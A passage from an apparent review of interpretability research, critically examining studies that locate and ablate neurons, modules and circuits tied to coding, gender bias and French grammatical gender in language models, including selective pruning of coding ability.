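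These results concern differences between programming languages, and they are weak evidence on whether the network has a part for coding in general. A neuron equally active in all eleven coding languages and silent in English would belong to such a part, but its entropy is ln 11, about 2.40, which is close to the maximum, so the method would discard it. Comparing all code with all English would avoid this problem.

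### Do neurons with similar functions form groups?

Neurons might also be organised into groups. Some transformers, called mixture-of-experts models, divide a feed-forward layer into explicit groups called "experts" and use only some of them for each token. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied one such model, Switch Transformer, along with T5, which has no experts. They grouped T5's neurons using correlations between them, without changing how the model works.

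They then tested 576 narrow abilities of three kinds: distinguishing two senses of a word, recognising true facts, and performing tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each ability, they found the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activity best predicted the right answer. A group counted as a "functional expert" if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance. The table gives the share of T5's groups that qualified.

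| Network and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, groups based on correlation | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups in the trained model qualified as experts on word senses. This is because the same neurons tend to be good at many word-sense tests, so a random group containing a few of them does well on all those tests. The 33.8% is therefore much weaker evidence of organisation than it would seem without this baseline. The results for tasks are more convincing, since random groups almost never qualified as experts on them.

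Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the groups affect performance. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in T5's last four layers, about 3% of all its groups, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. When the noise covered more than 6% of the groups, it did more damage than noise added to the same number of individually selected neurons. But it also harmed tasks that hadn't been used to choose the groups. This suggests that T5 has groups important for tasks in general, rather than a separate group for each task.

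The effect was small in Switch Transformer. Zhang and colleagues restricted the model to either functional or non-functional experts and then trained it further on each task. The average score was 74.45 with only functional experts, 72.78 with only non-functional experts, and 73.23 for the unrestricted model. The further training may have let the non-functional experts learn the tasks.

### How the number of modules affects the result

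Zhang and colleagues chose the abilities in advance, and coding was not among them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead let an algorithm group neurons and prompts at the same time. They recorded three Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a varied set of prompts. The algorithm then divided the neurons and the prompts into K pairs of groups, each pair being a module, so as to maximise this score:

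score = average activity within modules × balance

balance = K / Σ (1 / (neurons in module × prompts in module))

Activity here means distance from a neuron's usual value, so a neuron that is unusually quiet on a prompt counts as much as one that is unusually active. The balance term, which prevents the algorithm from putting nearly everything in one module, has a large effect. With 100 neurons, 100 prompts and two modules, an even split gives a balance of 2,500, while a split into one module of 90 neurons and 90 prompts and another of 10 and 10 gives about 198. The algorithm would choose the uneven split only if its average activity were more than twelve times that of the even split, even if the model had one small, specialised part.

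With K = 10, Yu and colleagues found a large module in Qwen2.5-3B that they labelled "Algorithmic Programming". With K = 20, they found several smaller programming modules instead, including one for analysing and debugging code and another for software and system programming. Similarly, separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing replaced a general writing module. They interpret this as a hierarchy of functions within the model.

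Much of this follows from the choice of K. The algorithm must assign every neuron to exactly one module and leave no module empty, so it would return 20 modules even for a network with no modular structure. Raising K from 10 to 20 forces large modules to break up. On this evidence, it is therefore meaningless to ask how many programming modules Qwen2.5-3B has. But the choice of K does not force the modules to have recognisable subjects, so their labels are still somewhat informative. Evidence for a hierarchy would be stronger if most neurons in the smaller programming modules came from the large one, since the algorithm does not require this.

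The score cannot be used to choose K either. Between K = 10 and K = 20, average activity within modules rose from 0.784 to 1.107, as expected with finer groups, while the overall score fell by almost two thirds because smaller modules have a lower balance. Yu and colleagues also ran a more independent test, in which a simple classifier predicted a prompt's category from the average activity of each module. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 55.5% with 5 modules to 74.3% with 10 and 81.7% with 15, but did not improve further with 20 (81.4%). K-means, a standard clustering method, reached 78.8% with 20 modules, so most of the information was available without the new algorithm.

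The evidence for these modules comes from recording their activity, not from ablating them, so it is unclear how much any of them contributes to the model's answers.

### Where encoder models hold gender information

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, looked for information about gender in whole layers instead of single neurons. They studied encoders, models such as BERT that turn a text into lists of numbers for other systems to use. They used 396,347 English biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and occupation.

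Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured how much a layer's activations help to compress the gender labels, rather than judging a probe by its accuracy, as is usual. With two equally likely labels and no other information, storing each label takes one bit. A probe that predicts the labels reduces the number of bits needed, because only its mistakes and uncertain guesses take many bits. The researchers trained the probe on a small block of biographies, used it to encode the labels of the next block, retrained it on the larger set, and so on. A layer therefore scores well only if the probe can learn gender from few examples. A compression of 20 means that the labels take a twentieth of the original space.

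The models followed a similar pattern. Gender information decreased through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply to a peak in the final layer, where compression was about 23 in both sizes of BERT. This peak alone does not show that the bias is located in the final layer.

Finding gender information in a layer does not show that the model uses it. At the low point, gender was easier to extract from an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, than from the trained model. The untrained network had learned no stereotypes, but its activations still depended on the words in the biography, and a probe could use those activations to work out the person's gender.

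Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a layer as biased if its compression exceeds the random network's by some margin. This definition does not distinguish gender stereotypes from factual information about gender. Biographies usually contain names and pronouns, so a layer that correctly represents "she" as female could count as biased.

Their debiasing experiments also show that a model's behaviour can become less biased while the gender information in it increases. Retraining BERT-base with more dropout improved its scores on all three bias benchmarks, but compression in the final layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63. Training BERT-large from the start on text with altered gendered terms reduced the information most, lowering compression from 23.08 to 11.98. Applying the same method after training lowered it only to 20.34.

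Training the encoders to predict occupations sharply reduced their gender information, often to below that of the random baseline. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that any remaining bias in such a system may come mainly from the classifier added on top. Their results may not apply to models that generate text, such as GPT-2, which they did not test.

### Selecting units by activity and then removing them

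AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, combined recording with ablation. They borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, which respond more strongly to sentences than to meaningless strings. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, then ranked its units by how consistently they responded more strongly to the sentences than to the non-words.

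Each unit is one number in the residual stream after a given layer, not a feed-forward neuron. A model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers therefore has 131,072 units. Removing one is a blunt intervention because it erases whatever all the earlier layers have added to that number.

AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top-ranked units from ten models and compared the damage with the effect of removing random units. After losing the top 1%, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B, for example, repeated the word "fool". After losing the same number of random units, it continued normally with "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing only the top 0.125% caused a large drop on tests of grammar and language understanding, while removing random units had little effect. A comparison with random units matched for overall activity would have been a stricter test.

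The selected units responded less to C++ code and arithmetic than to sentences, but the ablations do not support the conclusion that models handle code elsewhere. The ablations show that the units are necessary for language, but not that they are specific to it. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand instructions, and so fails at every task presented in words. In people, by contrast, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

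The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic. If these units were specialised, removing them should have harmed performance most on difficult mathematics questions, and it clearly did in three of ten models. To find units for social reasoning, they compared activity on stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs or maps. They found evidence of specialised units in four of ten models.

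The ranking produces a top 1% in every model, even where removing those units did no special damage. Without the ablations, the researchers could not have told which of the ten models' "social units" mattered. The models that showed no special damage may still have a specialised part, since the social comparison used only ten stories of each kind, one benchmark and a fixed cut-off of 1%.

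## Disabling the parts linked to gender association

Researchers also change or remove parts of a model and measure the effect on the probabilities of "she" and "he", because recordings cannot show which parts make the model predict either word.

### Tracing the effect of one word

Vig and colleagues did this with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces an effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator of the drug's effect. Vig and colleagues treated a change of word in the prompt as the drug, and parts of GPT-2 as possible mediators.

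Let y be the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For "The nurse said that", y is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises it to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. If z is the activation of the part under study, the three effects are:

- total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1
- direct effect = y(man, with z as it was for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1
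- indirect effect = y(nurse, with z as it was for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect in this example is about 93. Suppose the prompt contains "nurse" but one part receives the activation it has for "man", and y rises from 0.14 to 0.28. The indirect effect through that part is then 1. A large indirect effect means that much of the word's influence passes through the part. McGrath and colleagues used "direct" and "indirect" for the effects of changing a part, whereas here the terms refer to the effects of changing a word.

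The average total effect over 2,873 prompts about professions was about 112 in GPT-2 small but only 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so training produces nearly all of the effect.

A tiny fraction of the units produced as much of the effect as all of them together. Vig and colleagues call the units neurons, but each is a single number in the residual stream at the profession word. Most of the units in that fraction were in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer) and in the first hidden layer. Their location makes the result less surprising, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word.

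To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and transferred the resulting attention weights one head at a time. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so ten heads that increase it can match the total for all 144.

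It is less clear that these parts carry a stereotype. A model with no preference would have y = 1, and replacing "nurse" with "man" raises y from about 1/7 to about 13. The rise to 1 removes the stereotype about nurses, but the rise beyond 1 comes from the factual gender of the word "man". A part could therefore have a large indirect effect by carrying only factual gender.

Vig and colleagues also tried a neutral replacement, changing the profession to "person" and measuring the probability of "they". In GPT-2 medium, the effect was spread much more evenly across the layers. The concentration they found with "man" may therefore come from the contrast between male and female, which stereotypes and facts have in common.

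### Three searches of the same model

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, compared three ways of finding the relevant attention heads in GPT-2 small. All three used prompts like "The nurse said that" and replaced activations with those from a prompt about a man or a woman:

- Causal mediation analysis ranks each head by its indirect effect.
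- Automated circuit discovery goes through the connections between parts and discards those it can replace without changing the model's performance on the task.
- A learned mask searches for a small set of heads that changes the pronoun as much as possible while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

Each of the three methods found about ten heads, and five heads were common to all three. The learned mask chose four that neither of the other methods found, perhaps because it is the only method that penalises changes to other predictions.

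All three methods found heads mostly in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found them in the middle layers of the same model. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts, because the earlier study had the model work out whom a pronoun refers to rather than predict the pronoun. The interventions also differed, since Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights and Chintam and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs. Which heads are identified as the gender heads of GPT-2 small therefore depends on the task and the method.

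Chintam and colleagues then retrained only the selected heads, on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows the percentage improvement over the original model, so negative numbers mean a worse result. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model prefers the more stereotypical of two similar sentences, and WinoBias tests stereotypes about whom a pronoun refers to. The last column uses the prompts from the search.

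| Parts retrained | Predicting ordinary text | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Profession prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −44.2 | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | −16.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Ten heads from the learned mask | −17.5 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Retraining a few heads damaged ordinary text prediction much less than retraining the whole model. Retraining ten random heads did about as little damage, so the advantage comes from changing fewer weights and not from choosing the right ones. On CrowS-Pairs, only retraining the selected heads improved the score, but on WinoBias, retraining random heads improved it slightly more.

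The retrained models were no worse at matching pronouns to the gender of the nouns they refer to, so retraining reduced a stereotype without obvious harm to their handling of factual gender. But the reduction was small. Retraining the heads from the learned mask lowered the share of CrowS-Pairs items on which the model preferred the stereotypical sentence from 58% to 55%, where 50% would mean no preference. Unlike removing a head, retraining it can change its response to "nurse" while preserving its response to "sister".

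### Circuits for stereotypes and for facts

Veloso and Schütze designed GKnow to test whether factual and stereotypical gender use the same parts of a model. Each prompt pairs a subject with an expected answer, and each of these can be a pronoun, an explicit gender word such as "female", a first name, a factually gendered noun or a stereotypically gendered term. The subject and answer are always of different kinds, which gives 20 types of prompt. The eight types with a stereotypically gendered term as subject or answer count as stereotypical, and the other twelve count as factual.

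| Prompt | Expected answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse is nice, isn't | she | stereotypical |
| The sister is a | nurse | stereotypical |
| The sister is nice, isn't | she | factual |
| She identifies as | female | factual |

Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts. They focused on prompts to be completed with a pronoun or a gender word, because the models gave the expected answers to other prompts a very low probability. For example, the expected name after a phrase like "Her name is" had a probability of less than 0.1%.

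They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each prompt needs a counterpart in which the subject has the opposite gender. The score of a connection from part u to part v is:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × average of ∂L/∂zᵥ over five steps from the counterpart to the original

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on the counterpart. The second factor measures how much a small change in the input to v would change the model's error L on the task. A connection scores highly if u responds to the change of subject and the answer is sensitive to what v receives. Averaging over five steps helps because sensitivity at a single point can be misleading. For example, when a model is almost certain of "she", a small change to any part barely affects the answer.

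Veloso and Schütze kept the highest-scoring connections, adding 10,000 at a time, until the circuit reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In models of this size, 10,000 connections are less than 1% of the total and 100,000 are less than 7%. The next table shows how much some of the circuits in Llama overlap, measured as the number of parts or connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

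| Circuits compared | Parts shared | Connections shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun after "nurse" and pronoun after "sister" | 66% | 46% |
| Gender word for "nurse" and gender word for "sister" | 84% | 42% |
| Pronoun after "nurse" and gender word for "nurse" | 56% | 11% |
| Pronoun after "sister" and gender word for "sister" | 47% | 14% |

The circuits differ mainly by the form of the answer, and only secondarily by whether it rests on a stereotype or a fact. The two circuits for stereotypical terms like "nurse" have much less in common with each other than either has with a circuit for factual terms like "sister". If the model had a separate part for stereotypes, the two "nurse" circuits should resemble each other more.

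A circuit found for one task can often perform another. The circuit for naming the gender of stereotyped subjects reproduced 80% of the model's behaviour on that task, and 100% on the factual task of naming the gender that goes with a pronoun, as in "She identifies as female". The circuit for the factual task of choosing a pronoun after words like "sister" also reproduced 75% of the model's behaviour on stereotyped words like "nurse".

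Part of this overlap may come from the design. The counterpart of a prompt about a nurse contains a factually male term, so the search picks out connections that distinguish a nurse from a man. These will include connections that carry factual gender, as happened when "nurse" was replaced by "man" in GPT-2. Circuit size also complicates the comparison. Each circuit is the smallest that reaches 80% on its own task, so a harder task may produce a larger circuit, which is likely to do well on other tasks too. Comparing circuits of equal size would be fairer.

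### Removing fifty neurons

Ablating neurons avoids both problems because it needs neither a counterpart prompt nor a faithfulness threshold. Veloso and Schütze scored each neuron with integrated gradients, which raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adds up the resulting changes in the probability of the expected word. They scored neurons on stereotypical prompts to be completed with a gender word, set the 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero, and tested the models on both kinds of prompt. The table gives the average share of probability for three words: the expected one, its opposite, and a neutral one ("they" or "person").

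| Prompts | Word | Llama before | Llama after | Olmo before | Olmo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | expected | 67.7% | 47.0% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
| Stereotypical | opposite | 28.9% | 23.8% | 26.6% | 31.1% |
| Stereotypical | neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| Factual | expected | 91.5% | 79.9% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| Factual | opposite | 7.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| Factual | neutral | 1.3% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

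In Olmo, removing the neurons lowered the probability of the expected word by about seven percentage points on both kinds of prompt. In Llama, it lowered the probability by 20.6 points on stereotypical prompts and 11.6 on factual ones. This difference is only weak evidence that the neurons are partly specific to stereotypes, because the probability started near 90% on factual prompts and near 68% on stereotypical ones, and a probability near 90% is harder to move. Comparing odds allows for this. The odds in favour of the expected word fell by a factor of 2.4 on stereotypical prompts, from about 2.1 to 0.9, and by a factor of 2.7 on factual prompts, from about 10.8 to 4.0. These odds are approximate because they come from averages, but they are no evidence that removing the neurons affected stereotypes more.

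Before the ablation, Llama ranked the expected word first on every factual prompt. Afterwards, it ranked another word first on about one in ten, and slightly more than half of these errors were words of the opposite gender.

The ablation would look successful on a benchmark made up only of stereotypical prompts, because Llama became less likely to choose the stereotypical word and much more likely to choose a neutral one. Its worse performance on words like "sister" would not affect the score.

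The problem is clear on DiFair, an older benchmark with one set of sentences that contain no clues about gender and another that contains clues such as names and pronouns. A large gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words indicates bias in the first set but is usually correct in the second. Removing the 50 neurons from Llama reduced the gap from 6.5 to 2.2 points on sentences without clues and from 45.6 to 15.3 on sentences with them. Both gaps fell by about two thirds, so the model favoured one gender less strongly whether or not the sentence contained clues.

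Mean-ablation did not separate stereotypes from facts any better. In Llama, it lowered the probability of the expected word by 6.1 points on stereotypical prompts and 3.3 on factual ones. In Olmo, the probability fell by 13.9 points on stereotypical prompts and 32.5 on factual ones. Setting 50 random neurons in Llama to zero had almost no effect, but random neurons are a weak baseline.

### Studies that report successful editing

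Several other groups report that they removed bias by editing neurons. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, studied BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is", where the model must fill in the next word. They also used integrated gradients, but measured changes in the gap between two answers:

score = w × average of ∂|P(female) − P(male)| / ∂w, as the activation rises from 0 to w

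Here w is the neuron's normal activation. The score estimates how much zero-ablating the neuron would reduce the gap. For example, if the gap is normally 0.16 and would be 0.10 with the neuron at zero, the score is about 0.06.

Liu and colleagues tested the selected neurons in FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa already trained on text meant to counter stereotypes. On prompts with negative adjectives, setting the neurons to zero reduced the gap between "female" and "male" by 23%, and doubling their activations increased it by 29%. Changing random neurons had little effect. These results are good evidence that the selected neurons influence the gap. But the prompts contain no information about the person's gender, so any reduction in the gap counts as an improvement.

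Liu and colleagues also used StereoSet, a benchmark that offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion for each sentence. They report that suppressing the neurons made the models fairer and preserved their ability to model language. StereoSet can show whether a model has started to favour unrelated completions, but it would not show whether the model still treats "sister" as female.

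*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) used a more careful method to select neurons for editing. It compared neurons on "A woman works as a" and "A man works as a" to find those that make "nurse" more likely after "woman". One neuron had an activation of 3.39 on the first prompt and 0.14 on the second, and the words it promoted most strongly were all professions. This neuron responds to the subject's actual gender and contributes to a stereotypical answer. Its activity alone does not show whether the model also uses it for harmless predictions about women.

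Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, added a check for side effects. They reduced 483,328 neurons to 150 candidates, including units inside attention heads, and excluded any that mattered mainly at the start-of-text marker. They then switched off each candidate separately, measured the effect on gender bias and on arithmetic, and selected 50. This should protect the model's general abilities, but a neuron that links "sister" to "she" could easily pass the arithmetic check, because arithmetic has little to do with gender.

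*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) concludes that bias is concentrated in small sets of neurons and that suppressing them has little effect on software-engineering tasks. The paper has a similar gap, as it leaves the connection between biased and factual neurons to future work.

The most recent of these studies, *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026), also compares selecting neurons by activity with selecting them by effect. It tested three models in four languages on seven kinds of bias, including gender. To select by activity, it used activation-probability entropy, which Kargaran and colleagues had used to find neurons for programming languages. To select by effect, it used the gap-based score from Liu and colleagues. The table shows the bias score before and after setting the selected neurons to zero.

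| Model | Before | Neurons chosen by activity | Neurons chosen by effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

In every model, choosing neurons by their effect worked better than choosing them by their activity, as one would expect if a neuron's activity is a poor guide to what it controls. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the activity method contrasted stereotypical sentences with Wikipedia sentences, which differ in much more than bias. So neurons that respond to short, informal sentences could also have scored well.

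The bias score has its own weakness. It comes from questions about two people that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown":

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

where b is the share of stereotypical answers among those other than "unknown". A model that guesses at random gives stereotypical answers half the time, so b is 0.5 and the score is 0, the same as for a model that always answers correctly. A fall from 0.47 to 0.07 could therefore reflect better judgement, random answers or some of each. The scores also combine all seven kinds of bias, so they do not show the effect on gender.

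Liu and colleagues showed that changing a few neurons can reduce a stereotypical preference, and Veloso and Schütze found the same in Llama. The two papers disagree about whether this removes bias, because only Veloso and Schütze measured the effect on factual gender.

One possible defence of neuron editing is that Veloso and Schütze used a cruder selection method. They chose neurons that raise the probability of the expected word, while Liu and colleagues chose neurons that widen the gap between two words. A neuron that raises both "female" and "male" would score highly on the first measure but not on the second. The Llama results suggest that Veloso and Schütze selected such neurons to some extent, since both gendered words lost probability to the neutral one on stereotypical prompts. Liu and colleagues had also treated ordinary integrated gradients as a weaker baseline. Testing Liu and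 colleagues' neurons on GKnow would help test this defence, but a gap-based score cannot distinguish a preference that comes from "nurse" from one that comes from "sister".

### Whether an edit works in new contexts

An edit that removes a bias in one setting may not remove it in others. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly for racial bias, so the results apply to gender only by analogy.

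They asked the model what price to offer a seller whose name was typical of either Black or white Americans. They measured bias as the average price for Black-associated names minus the average for white-associated names, divided by the standard deviation. The unedited model scored −0.59, meaning it suggested lower prices on average for sellers with Black-associated names.

To choose neurons, Ma and colleagues multiplied activations by weights and ranked the results separately for the two groups of names. They removed neurons that were in the top 40% for Black-associated names but not in the top 35% for white-associated ones. They tried three sources of data for this choice:

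| Neurons chosen from | Bias after removing neurons | Bias after removing attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Other situations, such as finance and services | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Removing neurons almost eliminated the bias when the researchers chose them using the same product they tested. Removing neurons chosen using other situations reduced the bias by only about 40%, and removing attention heads chosen that way had almost no effect. In every case, at least 98% of the suggested prices stayed within the original range, so the edits didn't make the model's answers absurd.

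Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. Their experiment probably makes the context-specific part look larger than it is. For the tests on new products and situations, they removed only neurons that appeared in all nine of the other lists. Fewer neurons meet that condition, and removing fewer would have a smaller effect even if the bias were completely general.

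For gender, the closest evidence comes from retraining GPT-2 small. Retraining attention heads chosen with prompts like "The nurse said that" improved scores on CrowS-Pairs, but on WinoBias it worked no better than retraining random heads. One would also expect this result if different expressions of a bias depended on partly different components.

### Grammatical gender in French

Researchers have found much clearer specialisation for grammatical gender, which is a property of nouns rather than of people. In French, "robe" (dress) is feminine and "sac" (bag) is masculine, and adjectives must agree with the noun's gender. Speakers have to learn the gender of each noun because they usually cannot infer it from the meaning.

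In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight small recurrent networks on French Wikipedia. They removed each network's 1,300 units one at a time and tested sentences such as "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), where the masculine noun "sac" comes between the feminine noun "robe" and its adjective. Each network had between one and five critical units, and removing a single one lowered performance by more than 40% in some constructions. These units became active at the noun and often held its gender until the adjective.

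Disabling these parts mainly impaired performance on feminine nouns. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the networks treat masculine as the default and need an active signal only for feminine. If so, accuracy on masculine nouns is weak evidence of a separate mechanism for masculine gender, since a network that always chose the masculine form would also get them right.

Several things could explain why French gender is easier to locate. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and must carry the noun's gender forward in its internal state, where a single unit may be enough to store it, whereas a transformer can use attention to look back at the noun. The networks were also tiny, and agreement is a narrow rule with one correct answer. It is therefore hard to tell whether the difference comes from the kind of gender or the kind of network. These units carry grammatical gender, so they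 are not evidence that a unit encodes stereotypes.

### A stereotype or gender in general

To test whether Llama has neurons for stereotypes alone, Veloso and Schütze selected neurons that were important for naming the gender of stereotyped subjects but not for the other tasks. Setting 50 of them to zero did not change any of the model's preferences, and the average probability of the expected word rose by 0.3 points on both stereotypical and factual prompts. A weaker effect was likely because excluding shared neurons also excludes many of the highest-ranked ones, but the result is still far from the 20.6-point loss that followed the removal of the original 50.

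Some of the shared neurons have an understandable function. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's final table of weights shows which words the neuron makes more or less likely. One neuron in Olmo's last layer pushes the scores of words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" in one direction and those of "she", "her" and "woman" in the other. It is important for predicting pronouns after stereotyped subjects, but also after names, explicit gender words and nouns like "sister". Removing it to weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" would also interfere with factual predictions, such as "she" after "sister".

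Some of the selected neurons may have an even broader function. Veloso and Schütze removed the five highest-scoring neurons from Olmo and examined the ten most likely next words for stereotypical pronoun prompts. The number of personal pronouns among them fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The model had become less likely to predict a pronoun of any gender.

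The evidence therefore suggests that researchers have mostly located parts that handle gender in general, and sometimes parts that handle pronouns. A plausible explanation is that "nurse" and "sister" both make the model represent a female person, which the same later neurons turn into "she". Removing those neurons would affect the pronoun the model predicts after either word. The stereotype would lie in the earlier step from "nurse" to female, which the model might learn separately for each occupation.

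Stereotypes may still be separable from facts. The ablations covered two models and only English. Whole neurons may also be too coarse a unit, and a mask over single weights or a learned feature spanning many neurons might separate the two. Retraining GPT-2 small reduced one measure of stereotyping without harming gender agreement. But none of the neuron-removal experiments on English gender clearly reduced stereotypes while leaving factual gender intact.

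## Disabling the parts linked to writing code

Writing code is a much broader ability than choosing a pronoun, so researchers who try to remove it often switch off thousands of neurons rather than fifty. Pochinkov and Schoots, who carried out the most direct test, wanted a way to delete dangerous skills from a model. They tried it on coding because coding is a common skill, has good datasets, and poses little risk to study.

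### Selective pruning

Their method, selective pruning, deletes the neurons that are most active on code relative to general text:

1. Calculate each neuron's ratio score from its mean absolute activation, with code as the "forget" data and general text as the "retain" data.
2. Delete the top 2% by setting their input and output weights to zero.
3. Measure how often the model's most likely next token is the right one, on code and on text.
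4. Score the remaining neurons again and repeat. After 50 rounds no neurons are left.

The code came from GitHub and covered many programming languages. The text came from the Pile, a large and varied collection. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so Pochinkov and Schoots left out the files labelled as GitHub. Each round deleted roughly 10,000 neurons from OPT-6.7B. For comparison, they also deleted neurons at random.

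Rescoring mattered mainly in the later rounds. Without it, accuracy on code sometimes rose as they deleted more neurons.

### The trade-off between code and text

The results form a curve, with accuracy on text on the horizontal axis and accuracy on code on the vertical, both as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The curve starts at the top right, with the intact model, and ends at the bottom left. If every deletion harmed both abilities equally, the curve would be a diagonal line. If the model had a separate part for code, the curve would drop straight down until coding was gone, and only then move left.

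The curve for OPT-6.7B lies between these extremes. By the time accuracy on text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. When the fall on code reached 80%, the fall on text was about 20%. Accuracy on code fell about seven times as much as accuracy on text in the first stage, but only about three times as much in the second, so the top-ranked neurons are the most specific to code.

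The results were similar for perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. When OPT-6.7B's perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, its perplexity on text had doubled.

Early experiments with selective pruning reduced each curve to a single number, the separability percentage:

separability = 100 × |1 − 2A|

where A is the area under the curve, in a square with sides of length 1. The diagonal has an area of 1/2 and scores 0%. A curve that drops straight down and then moves left has an area of 0 and scores 100%. Suppose a curve consists of two straight lines that meet where 80% of the accuracy on text and 20% of the accuracy on code remain. Its area is 0.2, so its separability is 60%.

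| Abilities compared | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | about 45–65% | about 65–75% |
| Python and code in general | about 0–20% | about 20–35% |

Python was much harder to separate from code in general than code was from text. Programming languages have a lot in common, and the general code also included some Python, so perfect separation was impossible.

The percentage can be the same for a useful edit and a destructive one. A curve that bends where 95% of text accuracy and 35% of code accuracy remain scores 60%, but so does one that bends at 65% and 5%, where the model has lost 35% of its text accuracy. The percentage also covers the whole curve, including the part where the model is too damaged to be useful. It uses the diagonal as its zero point, although random deletions might harm one ability more than the other. A low score may also mean only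 that the method selected the wrong neurons.

Pochinkov and Schoots also reversed the ranking, to remove general text prediction and keep code. This worked too, so either ability can be damaged more than the other, as a double dissociation requires. But both dissociations are partial, and some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than random deletion when the ranking was reversed. Code can't be fully independent of English, because programmers write comments and choose names in English.

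### Feed-forward neurons and attention neurons

Selective pruning can also delete attention neurons, the individual numbers that an attention head computes before it writes to the residual stream. The table shows the largest gap Pochinkov and Schoots found between the percentage of accuracy lost on code and the percentage lost on text.

| Neurons deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | RoBERTa-355M | Pythia-1.4B |
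|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward neurons separated code from text better than attention neurons did in three of the four models, but not in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that this is because only Pythia was trained without dropout. They had expected the opposite, because dropout encourages redundancy. Four models are too few to show whether dropout is the cause, especially as they also differ in their training data and design. Pythia's attention neurons separated code from text better than those in any of the other models, so its neurons are not less specialised in general.

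Deleting whole attention heads worked much less well than deleting attention neurons. On a slightly different measure of accuracy, the largest gap was 15 to 19 points for heads and 35 to 38 for neurons. A single head therefore seems to contain some neurons that matter more for code and others that matter more for text.

### Code compared with other kinds of text

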